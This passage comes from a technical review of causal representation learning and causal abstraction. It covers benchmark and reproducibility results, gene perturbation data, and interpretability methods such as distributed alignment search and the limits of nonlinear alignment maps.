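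The multi-view method received the camera images, a set of readings that depend only on the lamp's colours, and one sensor for each filter angle. It recovered the colours shared by the first two views, even though different colours can give similar readings in the second view, which violates the theorem's assumption of invertibility. The encoders for the angle sensors also recovered the filter angles, but the image encoder did not, even though the assumption holds for the angles and each sensor reading is almost exactly proportional to its angle. A network with the same architecture had learned the angles from labels, so the architecture was not too weak. Gamella and colleagues suspect that the angles are hard to find in the images without labels. Noise can't be the main cause, because the method performed about the same on simulated data.

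CITRIS also failed on both kinds of data. Unlike in its original tests, Gamella and colleagues did not use the true factors to choose among trained models, since a practitioner would not have them. They first reproduced results from the original papers on synthetic data and searched over many training settings, which makes simple programming errors less likely. They still can't rule out that another architecture or more data would help CITRIS or the multi-view method.

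The test used a single device, which was harder for the methods than its simple physics suggests. A later correction changed some statements in the paper, including one about the R² score for the multi-view method. Still, the results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to apply these methods to a new system, because the experimenters knew which assumptions each method needed and could choose the factors to fit them. They point out that even a method that passed the test might fail elsewhere.

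### Benchmarks and repeated runs

Simulated benchmarks have become more realistic. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos from 24 scenes, including people in rooms, colliding objects, robots and traffic. Most scenes have between three and about 100 factors, and users can change the causal model to fit a method's assumptions. Chen, Deng and colleagues conclude that the methods remain difficult to apply to complex images, despite progress in theory.

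R² and MCC can lead to different conclusions about the same model. In Li and colleagues' comparison of causal and traditional representation learning, models trained with a contrastive objective had an R² of 0.92 and 0.94 in two settings, but an MCC of only 0.36 and 0.62. Their representations contained nearly all the information about the factors but did not give each factor its own coordinate. Such models are good enough for predicting the factors when labels are available, but not for changing one factor at a time.

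An average can also hide large differences between factors. In *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026), a model that recovers the six joint angles of a robot arm from two cameras had an average MCC of 0.86, with individual joints ranging from 0.74 to 0.98, even though the data matched the method's assumptions.

Results can vary just as much from run to run. Varici and colleagues had an MCC of 0.98 in one run on images and 0.49 in another. A user could identify the bad runs by their reconstruction error and discard them without knowing the true factors. Reconstruction error did not identify the bad models among the 12,600 unsupervised ones, but the interventions in Varici and colleagues' data make the factors identifiable, so training only has to find the right solution.

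Sadeghi and Abd Almageed (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data*, tried to reproduce published results. They ran the public code for CausalVAE ten times on each of two datasets and computed the maximal information coefficient, the score that Yang and colleagues used.

| Dataset | Published score | Average of ten runs | Average of the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 95.1 ± 2.4 | 69.1 ± 21.7 | 81.2 ± 5.9 |
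| Flow | 72.1 ± 1.3 | 57.3 ± 26.6 | 74.1 ± 1.0 |

The Flow result is reproducible when only the better runs are kept, but the Pendulum result is not. Scores also vary between runs by far more than the few points by which the causal layer changed the published scores, so those differences are weak evidence of the layer's effect. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed could not repeat the experiments on photographs of faces because the public code did not include them.

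Scores may vary between papers partly because the papers match coordinates to factors differently. When Sadeghi and Abd Almageed changed which coordinate they assigned to which factor, the score for a single β-VAE trained on Flow ranged from 13 to 67. They used the best assignment in their own reruns.

On Pendulum, they also compared β-VAE, CausalVAE and a conditional VAE, which uses labels but has no causal layer. The table shows four of the eight scores. The last column measures how far the generated pictures are from real ones.

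| Model | Reconstruction | IRS | Information coefficient | Distance from real pictures (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 15.3 |
| Conditional VAE | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 14.6 |
| CausalVAE | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 169.1 |

CausalVAE's coordinates are the most closely related to the labels, but its pictures are the worst. To settle such conflicts, Sadeghi and Abd Almageed propose combining all eight scores into one number, based on the area of a chart. After rescaling, this number is the average of the eight scores. β-VAE comes first with 0.59 and CausalVAE last with 0.53, but on the average of the four disentanglement scores alone, CausalVAE leads by 0.60 to 0.44. The single number therefore depends mostly on how many scores of each kind it includes, and a user is better off choosing the score that matches the intended task.

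The review also questions the "true" graphs of some real datasets. A common graph for the face photographs treats a person's gender as a cause of whether their eyes are open. Another treats age and gender as independent, although statistical tests show that they are dependent in the photographs. Graph error on such data measures how much the recovered graph differs from someone's assumptions, which may be wrong.

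### Gene perturbation in single cells

Biologists can perform real interventions in large numbers. Moran and Aragam describe Perturb-seq, in which researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to delete, weaken or activate chosen genes, then measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. The latent factors would be gene programmes, groups of genes whose activity rises and falls together. Each perturbation provides one interventional environment, and untreated cells provide the observational one.

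Moran and Aragam cite a 2023 study by Jiaqi Zhang and colleagues, *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, as an example with real data. The study used a variational autoencoder with a causal model of the factors to predict what happens when two genes are perturbed together. Such predictions would be useful because there are far more pairs of genes than anyone can test (100 genes alone form 4,950 pairs).

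The most important baseline for this task adds up the effects of the single perturbations. If one perturbation lowers a gene's average activity by 1 unit and another lowers it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a drop of 1.5 when both are applied. A fully linear causal model whose interventions shift the factors' averages makes the same prediction. A latent causal model can therefore predict average activity better than this baseline only if it captures how the perturbations interact.

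Even a successful prediction would not show that the model had found the true gene programmes. The identity that Varici and colleagues use for unseen combinations of interventions implies that one can sometimes predict a combination from the single interventions without learning any factors. No one has measured the programmes directly, so researchers cannot compute an MCC for these data. They can compare the learned factors with known biology, or check whether a new perturbation changes only the factors that the model predicts it will. Both checks are weaker than comparing each factor with its true value.

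The theorems also may not apply to CRISPR experiments. CRISPR targets a gene, and a gene may belong to several programmes, so one perturbation can change several factors at once. Lee and colleagues allow for this, and they note that their condition on the targets suits experiments that perturb several genes together. However, their guarantees assume noise-free measurements.

### Does separation help with later tasks?

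The direct evidence is mixed and mostly dates from before 2025. The study of more than 12,000 models found no reliable sign that learning a task from better-separated representations takes fewer labels. In principle it should take fewer if the task depends on few factors. For example, a linear rule for the lamp's position needs one weight if the lamp has its own coordinate, but may need ten if the representation mixes ten factors. The learner benefits only if it looks for a rule with few weights, and the advantage disappears when there are plenty of labels.

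The clearest positive result in this literature on changed distributions is also old. It comes from a 2020 test by Shen and colleagues on photographs of faces, where the task suited their model. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* cites further studies from 2016 to 2024 in which models that use causal structure generalised better. But Chen, Deng and colleagues point out that real datasets usually have no record of the true factors, so a better score on a later task may come from useful correlations instead of recovered causes.

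The evidence doesn't clearly show that separating factors helps a model generate new combinations of them. BISCUIT generated new combinations in 2023, but so did the entangled model that Träuble and colleagues examined in 2020. Separation makes a new combination easier to specify, since a user can set one coordinate and leave the rest alone, but an entangled model may be able to generate it just as well.

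Causal questions differ in how much separation they need. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* explains that even element-wise recovery may not be enough to estimate the average effect of a treatment. Suppose the true outcomes are 1 and 3 for two untreated patients and 2 and 2 for two treated ones. Both averages are 2, so the estimated effect is zero. If the learned coordinate is the square of the outcome, the averages become 5 and 4, and the treatment seems to lower the outcome. The coordinate has a rank correlation of 1 with the outcome, but the estimate is wrong because the coordinate is on a different, unknown scale. Estimating the average effect requires measuring the outcome directly, or at least knowing the coordinate's scale.

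Block-wise recovery is sufficient for other questions. If age and income both affect who gets a treatment and how well they do, a researcher has to adjust for both, but the representation doesn't have to separate them, because any invertible mixture of the two contains the same information.

Changing one concept without changing others is a harder test. Mueller and colleagues found that language model features with high disentanglement scores often changed several concepts when used to steer the model's output.

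## When does a simple causal model describe what a neural network computes?

Researchers can read every activation in a neural network exactly and set it to any value, which they can't do with a brain or a cell. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that we already know every low-level causal fact about a network, but its weights and activations are too complicated to explain how it solves its task. An explanation would be a short algorithm that correctly summarises how the network behaves, including when someone changes its activations.

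### Two causal models and a translation

A network is a structural causal model whose variables are its inputs, activations and outputs. Each activation is a function of earlier ones, and there are no noise terms, so the input determines everything else. An algorithm is also a causal model. Suppose a network adds three numbers a, b and c, and we suspect that it starts with the first two:

S = a + b
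output = S + c.

The network is the low-level model and the algorithm is the high-level one. To compare them we need two translations. One, τ, turns a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

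τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i).

In other words, intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. This is stricter than requiring the same outputs. An algorithm that adds b and c first always gives the same answers as ours, but it differs under interventions because it has no variable for a + b.

Exact transformation alone doesn't tie each high-level variable to its own part of the network. Constructive abstraction does this with an alignment, which has two components:

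- a partition of the network's variables into one cell for each high-level variable, plus a remainder that the algorithm ignores
- a map from the activations in each cell to the value of its high-level variable.

For example, suppose one hidden neuron computes h₁ = a + b and another copies the third number, h₂ = c. The cell for S contains only h₁, and h₂ goes into the remainder because it only copies c.

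Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any alignment amounts to three steps: drop the remainder, merge each cell into a single variable, and merge values that count as the same. The last step is easy to get wrong. They illustrate the steps with a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers p and q. Its three hidden neurons compute max(p − q, 0), max(q − p, 0) and p + q, and the output is half their sum. They drop the third neuron, merge the first two, and keep only whether p is larger. The resulting algorithm returns p if it is larger and q otherwise.

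They call this algorithm a constructive abstraction, and it always gives the right output, but it fails under intervention. When p = 2 and q = 5, setting the first two neurons to 5 and 0 (their values for p = 6 and q = 1) makes the network return (5 + 0 + 7)/2 = 6. The corresponding intervention on the algorithm sets its merged variable to "p is larger", and the algorithm returns 2. The abstraction works if the merged variable stores |p − q| instead and the algorithm returns (|p − q| + p + q)/2.

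### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention exposed this error. We run the network on a base input and on a source input, copy the activations in one cell from the source run into the base run, and let the base run continue. We then do the same to the algorithm and compare the outputs.

In the three-number example, let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6). S is 3 in the base run and 9 in the source run, so replacing the base value with the source value should give 9 + 3 = 12. The network passes because copying h₁ from the source run changes h₁ from 3 to 9, which makes the output 12.

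One correct prediction is weak evidence, however. If the neuron had computed a + c, the swap would have given 10 + 2 = 12, and if it had computed b + c, 11 + 1 = 12. The results match because each source number is 3 larger than the corresponding base number. The source (4, 5, 9) separates the hypotheses, since swapping a + b still gives 12 but swapping either of the other sums gives 15.

Under the hypothesis, activations copied from a real input have a known meaning, whereas arbitrary activations may not correspond to any value of S. Using only copied activations gives a weaker guarantee. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) uses the name "interchange abstraction" for a relation that has to hold only for states that arise from real inputs.

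For a small enough task, researchers can test every swap. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use a task called "hierarchical equality", where the input is two pairs of shapes and the answer is true if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm has one variable for each pair, which records whether its shapes match. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one variable and 531,441 for swapping both from separate sources. They set a network's weights by hand to implement this algorithm, and the network passed every test.

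Trained networks rarely do, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction) / (all swaps tested).

If the base and source are always the same input, this is just the share of ordinary outputs on which network and algorithm agree. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, stresses that the number is an average over a chosen set of inputs and swaps. An explanation with many variables faces a milder test if each variable is swapped with probability 0.1 than with probability 0.5. The average also has a sampling error. For n randomly drawn swaps, with n fixed in advance, a 95% margin is

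√(ln 40 / 2n),

or about 4 percentage points for 1,000 swaps. This margin is no longer valid if someone keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good.

Perfect accuracy shows that the cell for S contains everything the output needs from a and b, but not that the network has already added them. Suppose the network still stores a and b in two separate neurons. If we put both neurons in the cell for S and map them to their sum, every swap succeeds, since copying 4 and 5 into the base run also gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

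### Distributed alignment search

Early work looked for cells made of whole neurons. But a network has no reason to store each variable in its own neurons, just as a model trained on images has no reason to give each factor its own coordinate. Suppose the two hidden neurons of the adding network are

h₁ = 0.8S − 0.6c
h₂ = 0.6S + 0.8c,

and the output is 0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which equals S + c. The activations are (0.6, 4.2) for the base (1, 2, 3) and (3.6, 10.2) for the source (4, 5, 6). Copying h₁ gives an output of 6.6, copying h₂ gives 14.4 and copying both gives 15. None of these is the predicted 12, although the network does contain S, along the direction (0.8, 0.6).

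Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, swaps a direction or subspace instead of whole neurons:

h′ = h_b + R_Sᵀ(R_S h_s − R_S h_b).

Here h_b and h_s are the base and source activations, and the rows of R_S are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace for S. With R_S = (0.8, 0.6), the source component is 9 and the base component is 3. The update adds 6 × (0.8, 0.6) to the base activations, which gives (5.4, 7.8). The value of c stays at 3, and the output is 12.

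This is a soft intervention on the neurons, since both still depend partly on the base input, but a hard intervention on S in the rotated coordinates. One can therefore rotate the network's activations and then apply the definition of constructive abstraction to the rotated network.

Each training example consists of a base, a source and the algorithm's output after the swap. DAS uses gradient descent to find a rotation that makes this output more probable, and leaves the network's weights unchanged. The researcher still has to choose the algorithm, the layer and the number of dimensions for each variable.

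### What the first experiments found

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality, with random vectors in place of shapes. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces for the two equality variables with an accuracy of up to 1.00, where guessing would give about 0.5. A search over groups of whole neurons reached 0.60, and the neuron-aligned version closest to the DAS solution reached 0.73. An alternative algorithm that stores the identity of the first object reached at most about 0.55 in any layer.

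They also checked whether the subspace for "the first two objects are equal" just stored the objects themselves. A second rotation, trained to find the first object's identity inside that subspace, scored 0.51, so the network had computed the relation and not just stored the two objects.

The second experiment had the opposite result. It used BERT, a language model from 2018, trained further to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word. For example, "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". A negation reverses the relation, so "not playing sitars" does not imply "not playing instruments". The algorithm has one variable for whether there is a negation and another for whether the first word implies the second. With 256 dimensions for each variable, DAS reached an accuracy of 1.00 in layer 9, compared with 0.51 for the closest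 set of whole neurons. But the subspace for the relation between the words could be split into one part for each word with an accuracy of 0.98. BERT had stored the two words rather than their relation, as in the example with a and b in separate neurons, and DAS alone could not distinguish the two cases.

These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to find the rotation. To see how much DAS could achieve by searching alone, Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied it to untrained networks with random weights. It failed on small ones, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. So in a large enough network, a search can find directions that happen to give the right answers.

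### Boundless DAS and Alpaca

Trying every possible number of dimensions is impractical for a large language model. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) uses gradient descent to set the number too. Its version, Boundless DAS, gives each variable a range of the rotated coordinates with adjustable ends. At first the ends are blurred, so a coordinate near one is only partly swapped. Training gradually sharpens them until every coordinate is either inside or outside the range.

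They studied Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt told it to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. The table lists four algorithms that would solve the task and the highest swap accuracy found for each across the layers and word positions tested.

| Intermediate variables | Highest accuracy | Approximate baseline |
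|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower price, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the two prices | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The two prices as a single interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The first two algorithms explain Alpaca about as well as possible given its own errors. Accuracy can exceed 85% because a swap sometimes corrects a wrong answer. At one important position in layer 10, replacing the learned rotation with a random one reduced the second algorithm's accuracy from 0.83 to 0.53. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5–10% of the space.

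Because a flexible search can overfit, the transfer tests are more convincing than the scores in the table. A rotation learned with prices of $5.49 and $8.49 was equally accurate, at 0.95, with prices of $2.51 and $5.51. Accuracy was 0.83 in each of two other tests, one in which Wu and colleagues put irrelevant text before the prompt and one in which they changed the answers from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". In a version of the model with random weights, the search reached an accuracy of 0.69, little better than always giving the most common answer, and accuracy dropped to zero in every transfer test.

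Researchers still use these methods. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies DAS to a Llama model and concludes that the model uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as the months of the year. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses Boundless DAS to look for the carried digit in four-digit addition. The learned subspaces take up slightly more than half of the activation's 4,096 dimensions. Swapping half the activation gives much weaker evidence of where a variable is stored than swapping 5–10% does.

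Wu and colleagues wrote that an accuracy of 100% would establish a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. A low accuracy would not rule out the structure, since the network might store the variable nonlinearly or use an algorithm nobody thought of. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue that a match under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description. The two positions are compatible if "correct" only means that the network satisfies the definition.

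Their argument starts from a thought experiment. Suppose one direction in a language model, n, controls the verb, with "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. A neuron, g, is −3 when the subject is a man and 3 when the subject is a woman, but it has no outgoing connections. All the subjects are singular, so n = −1. Copying the diagonal component (g + n)/√2 from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man raises both g and n by 3, so n becomes 2 and the verb changes to "are". The subject's gender seems to control the verb, although the model never uses g.

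In this example, we can detect the mistake from ordinary outputs, because without a swap the model still writes "the woman is". This check doesn't work if the proposed algorithm already gives the same answers as the model. Sutter and colleagues report that DAS finds such "parasite features" in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, when it uses linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

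### What to do when accuracy is imperfect

If 70% of swaps succeed, the algorithm might be right for 70% of the inputs, or it might be misleading for all of them. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, met this problem when they trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They tested each of the possible intermediate variables in each layer:

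- Up to layer 4, DAS could find a, b and c separately.
- Between layers 4 and 11, all the variables except the full sum were only partly accurate. The best were a + b and c. This fits the way GPT-2 reads from left to right, since it can combine b with a before it reaches c.
- At layer 11, DAS could find only the full sum.

A variable for the full sum was perfectly accurate in every layer, even before any addition had taken place. Swapping everything the output depends on always succeeds, so the accuracy of this "trivial" algorithm gives no information about the intermediate steps.

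Pîslar and colleagues propose that, in the same layer, the network may be at different stages for different inputs. They divide the inputs into groups and assign an algorithm to each. For example, the combined model might use *a* + *b* for some inputs, keep *a* separate for others and use the trivial algorithm for the rest. To form the groups, they test swaps between all pairs of inputs and add inputs to a group while the accuracy within it stays above a chosen threshold. They call the share of inputs with a non-trivial algorithm the "strength" of the explanation. A higher threshold makes the explanation more accurate but usually weaker.

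They also trained GPT-2 small on logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. With a required accuracy of 100%, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. With a required accuracy of 80%, single algorithms covered every input, so combining them did not increase coverage.

The greedy procedure lists inputs but doesn't explain what they have in common. Li, Tan and colleagues (*Bucketing the Good Apples*, 2026) try to turn such a list into a rule. They connect two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, look for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

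Their simplest test used GPT-2 small trained on a formula with three true-or-false conditions:

output = (o₁ and o₂) or o₃.

At an early position, DAS found a subspace for the output with an accuracy of 0.78. When "o₁ and o₂" is false, the output equals o₃, so on those inputs a subspace that contains only o₃ works as well as one that contains the output. If each condition is true half the time, a subspace with only o₃ would score 26/32, or 0.81, which is close to the observed accuracy. The researchers therefore added "o₁ and o₂" to the algorithm as a separate variable. Repeating the procedure on this variable separated o₁ from o₂. The result also ruled out a different algorithm with the same outputs, "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)".

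The method also works on a language model not trained for the task. Gemma-2-2B was given ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer from the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were interchangeable. The hypothesis held mainly for the first three statements and the last one, and failed for those in the middle. A classifier based on position selected new inputs with a swap accuracy of 90%. A classifier based on the model's internal features, from a sparse autoencoder, reached 98%, so position alone does not determine when the hypothesis holds.

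High accuracy within a group can also be nearly uninformative. Li, Tan and colleagues looked in Llama-3.1-8B for a subspace that stores the language spoken in a city separately from its country, continent and time zone. Accuracy was 14.3% overall but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping English for English should change nothing, so a subspace with no information about language would also pass this test. Only swaps between languages can show that the subspace stores the language, and most of those failed.

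## How do the requirements for causal abstraction compare with those for recovering latent factors?

Recovering latent factors from images and finding an algorithm inside a network both require dividing a set of numbers into parts that can be changed separately. For example, an encoder for the lamp and its shadow should give each position its own coordinates, and a network that adds three numbers might give a + b its own subspace. The two tasks have similar requirements but meet them in different ways.

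| Requirement | Recovering latent factors | Finding a causal abstraction of a network |
|---|---|---|
| A partition into parts that can change separately | Groups of factors, which depend on how the data arose | Groups of neurons or rotated coordinates, which a researcher or a search chooses |
| A map into the parts | An encoder that undoes the mixing function and keeps everything about the factors | A map for each part, which reads off a high-level value and may discard the rest |
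| Interventions that reach each part | The data must already contain them, or some other variation must replace them | The researcher performs them on any part, as often as needed |
| Limits on the map | Invertible mixing, plus a restricted form or enough environments | Usually a rotation, by assumption |
| A standard of success | Agreement with the process that produced the data | Agreement between network and algorithm under intervention |

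In factor recovery, the data determine how the factors are divided. A learner can separate the lamp from the shadow only if some intervention or other variation affects them differently. In causal abstraction of a network, a researcher usually writes down an algorithm first and then searches for parts of the network that fit the algorithm's variables.

An encoder that recovers latent factors must keep every difference between factor values, since it has to undo the mixing function. In causal abstraction, the map for a + b is meant to discard some differences, because 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 should give the same value.

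The requirements differ most in their interventions. Networks are easier to intervene on, because researchers can set any activation to any value and run the network again, whereas nobody can move the lamp in an old photograph. But more interventions do less to rule out a wrong algorithm than to rule out wrong latent factors. Moving the lamp is the same event whichever coordinates the learner uses, so the resulting images can show that a model is wrong. In DAS, the proposed subspace determines which part of the activations gets swapped, so a different proposal means a different set of interventions.

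### Coordinate changes that preserve an abstraction

Block-identifiability leaves the coordinates inside each block undetermined, so two trained models may represent the same block in different coordinates. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, worked out when an intervention on a block keeps its high-level meaning after such a change of coordinates. They start from a constructive abstraction in which each block of coordinates determines one high-level concept, and they consider hard interventions on whole blocks.

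Now describe the same representation in new coordinates y = T(x), where T is any invertible function, and translate the mechanisms and interventions too. All the predictions remain correct, because only the description has changed. Zaghw and colleagues ask for two further things:

- Each concept still depends on its own group of coordinates, and the groups do not overlap.
- An intervention that set a whole block to a constant still sets a whole group to a constant.

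Their theorem states that T preserves every abstraction built on the blocks exactly when

T = σ ∘ D,

where D applies a separate invertible function to each block and σ then reorders the coordinates. The reordering may scatter a block's coordinates among those of other blocks, as long as the researcher keeps track of where they went. It may only put a coordinate in a place that allows the same set of values.

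One half of the proof is direct. To read a concept after the change, we put the coordinates back in order, undo D inside the block and apply the old map. An intervention that set the block to the constant i now sets the moved block to the constant D(i). For the other half, Zaghw and colleagues use the most demanding abstraction, in which each concept is the complete value of its block. If T preserves this abstraction, each old block must be a function of a single new group. That function must be one-to-one, since otherwise two different new states would correspond to the same old state. So T must consist of separate invertible functions and a reordering.

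Two bits are enough to show how a change outside this class fails. Let x₁ and x₂ each be a block and a concept, and let

y₁ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
y₂ = x₂,

where ⊕ (exclusive or, XOR) gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Since x₁ = y₁ ⊕ y₂, the first concept now needs both new bits, while the second still needs y₂, so no partition gives each concept its own group. Setting x₁ to 0 now makes y₁ equal to y₂, which copies one coordinate into the other instead of setting it to a constant. The high-level predictions are still exact for interventions translated in this way, but the partition is gone.

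A description in terms of the lamp and the sway fails in the same way as one in terms of the lamp and the shadow. In the coordinates z₁ and z₁ + z₂, projecting a patch at 0.8 sets the second coordinate to z₁ + 0.8, which still varies with the lamp.

A change of coordinates outside the class must break at least one abstraction, but it may leave a particular one intact. As an example, Zaghw and colleagues take four bits in two blocks, with the concepts x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₃ ⊕ x₄, and add x₃ to both bits of the first block, giving y₁ = x₁ ⊕ x₃ and y₂ = x₂ ⊕ x₃. This mixes the blocks, but the two additions cancel, so y₁ ⊕ y₂ still equals the first concept. The example does not meet their full definition, though the theorem does not depend on it. The concepts keep separate coordinates, but the translated interventions are no longer hard, because setting the first block to (0, 1) in the old coordinates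 sets it to (x₃, 1 ⊕ x₃) in the new ones, which is not a constant.

Independent subspace analysis and additive decoders leave only ambiguities in the harmless class, but the guarantee covers only edits to whole blocks. Suppose a learner returns the lamp (z₁) and the shadow (z₂) as the block (z₁ + z₂², z₁ + z₂ + z₂²). With the lamp at 1 and the shadow at −1, the coordinates are (2, 1). To move the lamp to 2 and leave the shadow in place, we must change both coordinates, giving (3, 2). If we change only the first coordinate, setting it to 3, the lamp moves to −1 and the shadow to −2.

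### Moving an edit between autoencoders

Zaghw and colleagues also tested whether an edit that works in one trained model still works in another. They generated observations of ten numbers from four independent factors. One part of each observation depends on s₁ and u₁, the other on s₂ and u₂, and the observation is their sum. The high-level model contains only s₁ and s₂. They trained a reference autoencoder and ten others from different random seeds, each with an additive decoder and two blocks of two coordinates. To change s₁, they proceeded as follows:

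1. Use labelled examples to find the reference block that contains s₁, and fit a linear formula that reads s₁ off it.
2. Move the block to the nearest point at which the formula gives the desired value. Many points do, because the block also contains u₁.
3. Encode the same observations with both models, fit a linear map between matching blocks, and use it to carry the edited block over to the other model.
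4. Decode the result and compare it with the observation that the true process produces when only s₁ changes.

They measured errors as a share of the variance in the observations, so an error of 0 is perfect and an error of 1 is as bad as always guessing the average. Before testing any edits, they discarded models with a reconstruction error above 0.01, which left only four of the ten additional models. Those four had reconstruction errors of about 0.008, while the other six had errors of about 0.10. The transferred edits in the four remaining models had errors between 0.009 and 0.012, so the transfer added little to the reconstruction error.

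The low error also means that u₁ hardly changed, which the theorem does not guarantee. If the block had been a skewed mixture of s₁ and u₁, moving to the nearest point would have changed both.

Most of the training runs failed, even though the decoder had the same additive form as the true process and the researchers had labels for the concepts and could encode the same observations with both models. The high-level model has no arrows because s₁ and s₂ are independent, so the experiment tests whether an edit carries over but not whether its effects spread correctly to other concepts. Zaghw and colleagues leave real networks, soft interventions and approximate abstractions to future work.

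### When the map can be any invertible function

The theorem on blocks takes the partition as given. Inside a known block, even a strongly nonlinear change of coordinates does no harm. The trouble starts when a nonlinear map may also choose the blocks. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that almost any algorithm then matches almost any network on every interchange intervention. They make five assumptions:

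- The possible inputs form a countable set, as strings of text do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

A simplified example shows how such a map can work. Suppose a network stores a, b and c separately and adds them at the end, and we test the claim that it first computes b + c. The map translates each activation into two codes, the value of b + c and a label unique to the input. A swap combines the source's value with the base's label. If the base and source have the same value, the combination is the base itself, and the output is right because the network solves the task. If the values differ, no real input has this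 combination, so we can map it to any activation that gives the output the algorithm predicts. For the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9), that output is 1 + 14 = 15. We could test the claim that the network first computes a + b in the same way, choosing an activation with the output 9 + 3 = 12, so both claims pass every test.

The map is then a lookup table for the algorithm's predictions. A rotation can't act as one, because it fixes what every combination of coordinates stands for. Nonlinear maps caused a similar problem in unsupervised factor recovery, where they could turn mixed factors into independent ones with the right distribution. Interventions on the real factors help with factor recovery but not with causal abstraction, because the map can fit the result of every swap.

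Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find such maps, using reversible neural networks, which are invertible by design. On the hierarchical equality task, rotations found the equality variables much less accurately in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network held them. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in a network with random weights, it exceeded 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

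Their second task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was mentioned first or second. They tested four Pythia language models, ranging from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but nonlinear maps were perfectly accurate at every size when the models had random weights. After full training, the maps were less accurate in the two smallest models. In the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 steps.

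The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover these results. Training the map on the algorithm's correct answers can evidently supply an ability that the network lacks.

### Which limits on the map are reasonable?

Sutter and colleagues point out the main limit of their own theorem. It proves that a suitable map exists, but not that one can learn the map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The map's accuracy was high on new sentences with familiar names but low on sentences with names absent from training. A test on new data is therefore informative only if it changes something the map could have memorised. The rotations found in Alpaca passed tests of this kind.

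One can also restrict the map to rotations or other linear maps, which is reasonable if networks store their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that, at the time, nobody knew of a pretrained language model that stored a causal variable nonlinearly. The clearest nonlinear case came from small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. The more recent *Parasite Features* cites growing evidence that language models use representations too complex for the linear view. Neuroscientists similarly disagree about whether arbitrary linear maps from brain activity to models are too permissive or too restrictive.

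The same paper also describes a trade-off among linear maps. Rotations failed on tasks that need more flexibility, but more flexible maps are more likely to find parasite features. The paper recommends trying flexible maps when simple ones fail, then checking whether the pathway is real. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a different restriction: its linear maps never lengthen a vector, so they can't amplify a faint trace of a variable.

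One result from the Pythia models supports using rotations. In the largest model, their accuracy rose with the model's performance, as one would expect if they measured something the model had learned. The researchers found this suggestive but could not justify it formally, and rotations sometimes scored higher than the model. The reason for choosing a particular limit has to come from outside the test, as it does for the form of the mixing function in factor recovery.

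### Learning the high-level model from activations

Testing algorithms one at a time works only if someone can guess the right one, which is plausible for addition but not for a network that predicts how proteins fold. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the high-level variables directly in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*. They assume that the causal graph among the neurons has low rank, meaning that a few hidden factors carry all the influence between neurons. If 100 neurons affect 100 others through a single factor, 100 links into the factor and 100 out of it describe all 10,000 neuron-to-neuron effects.

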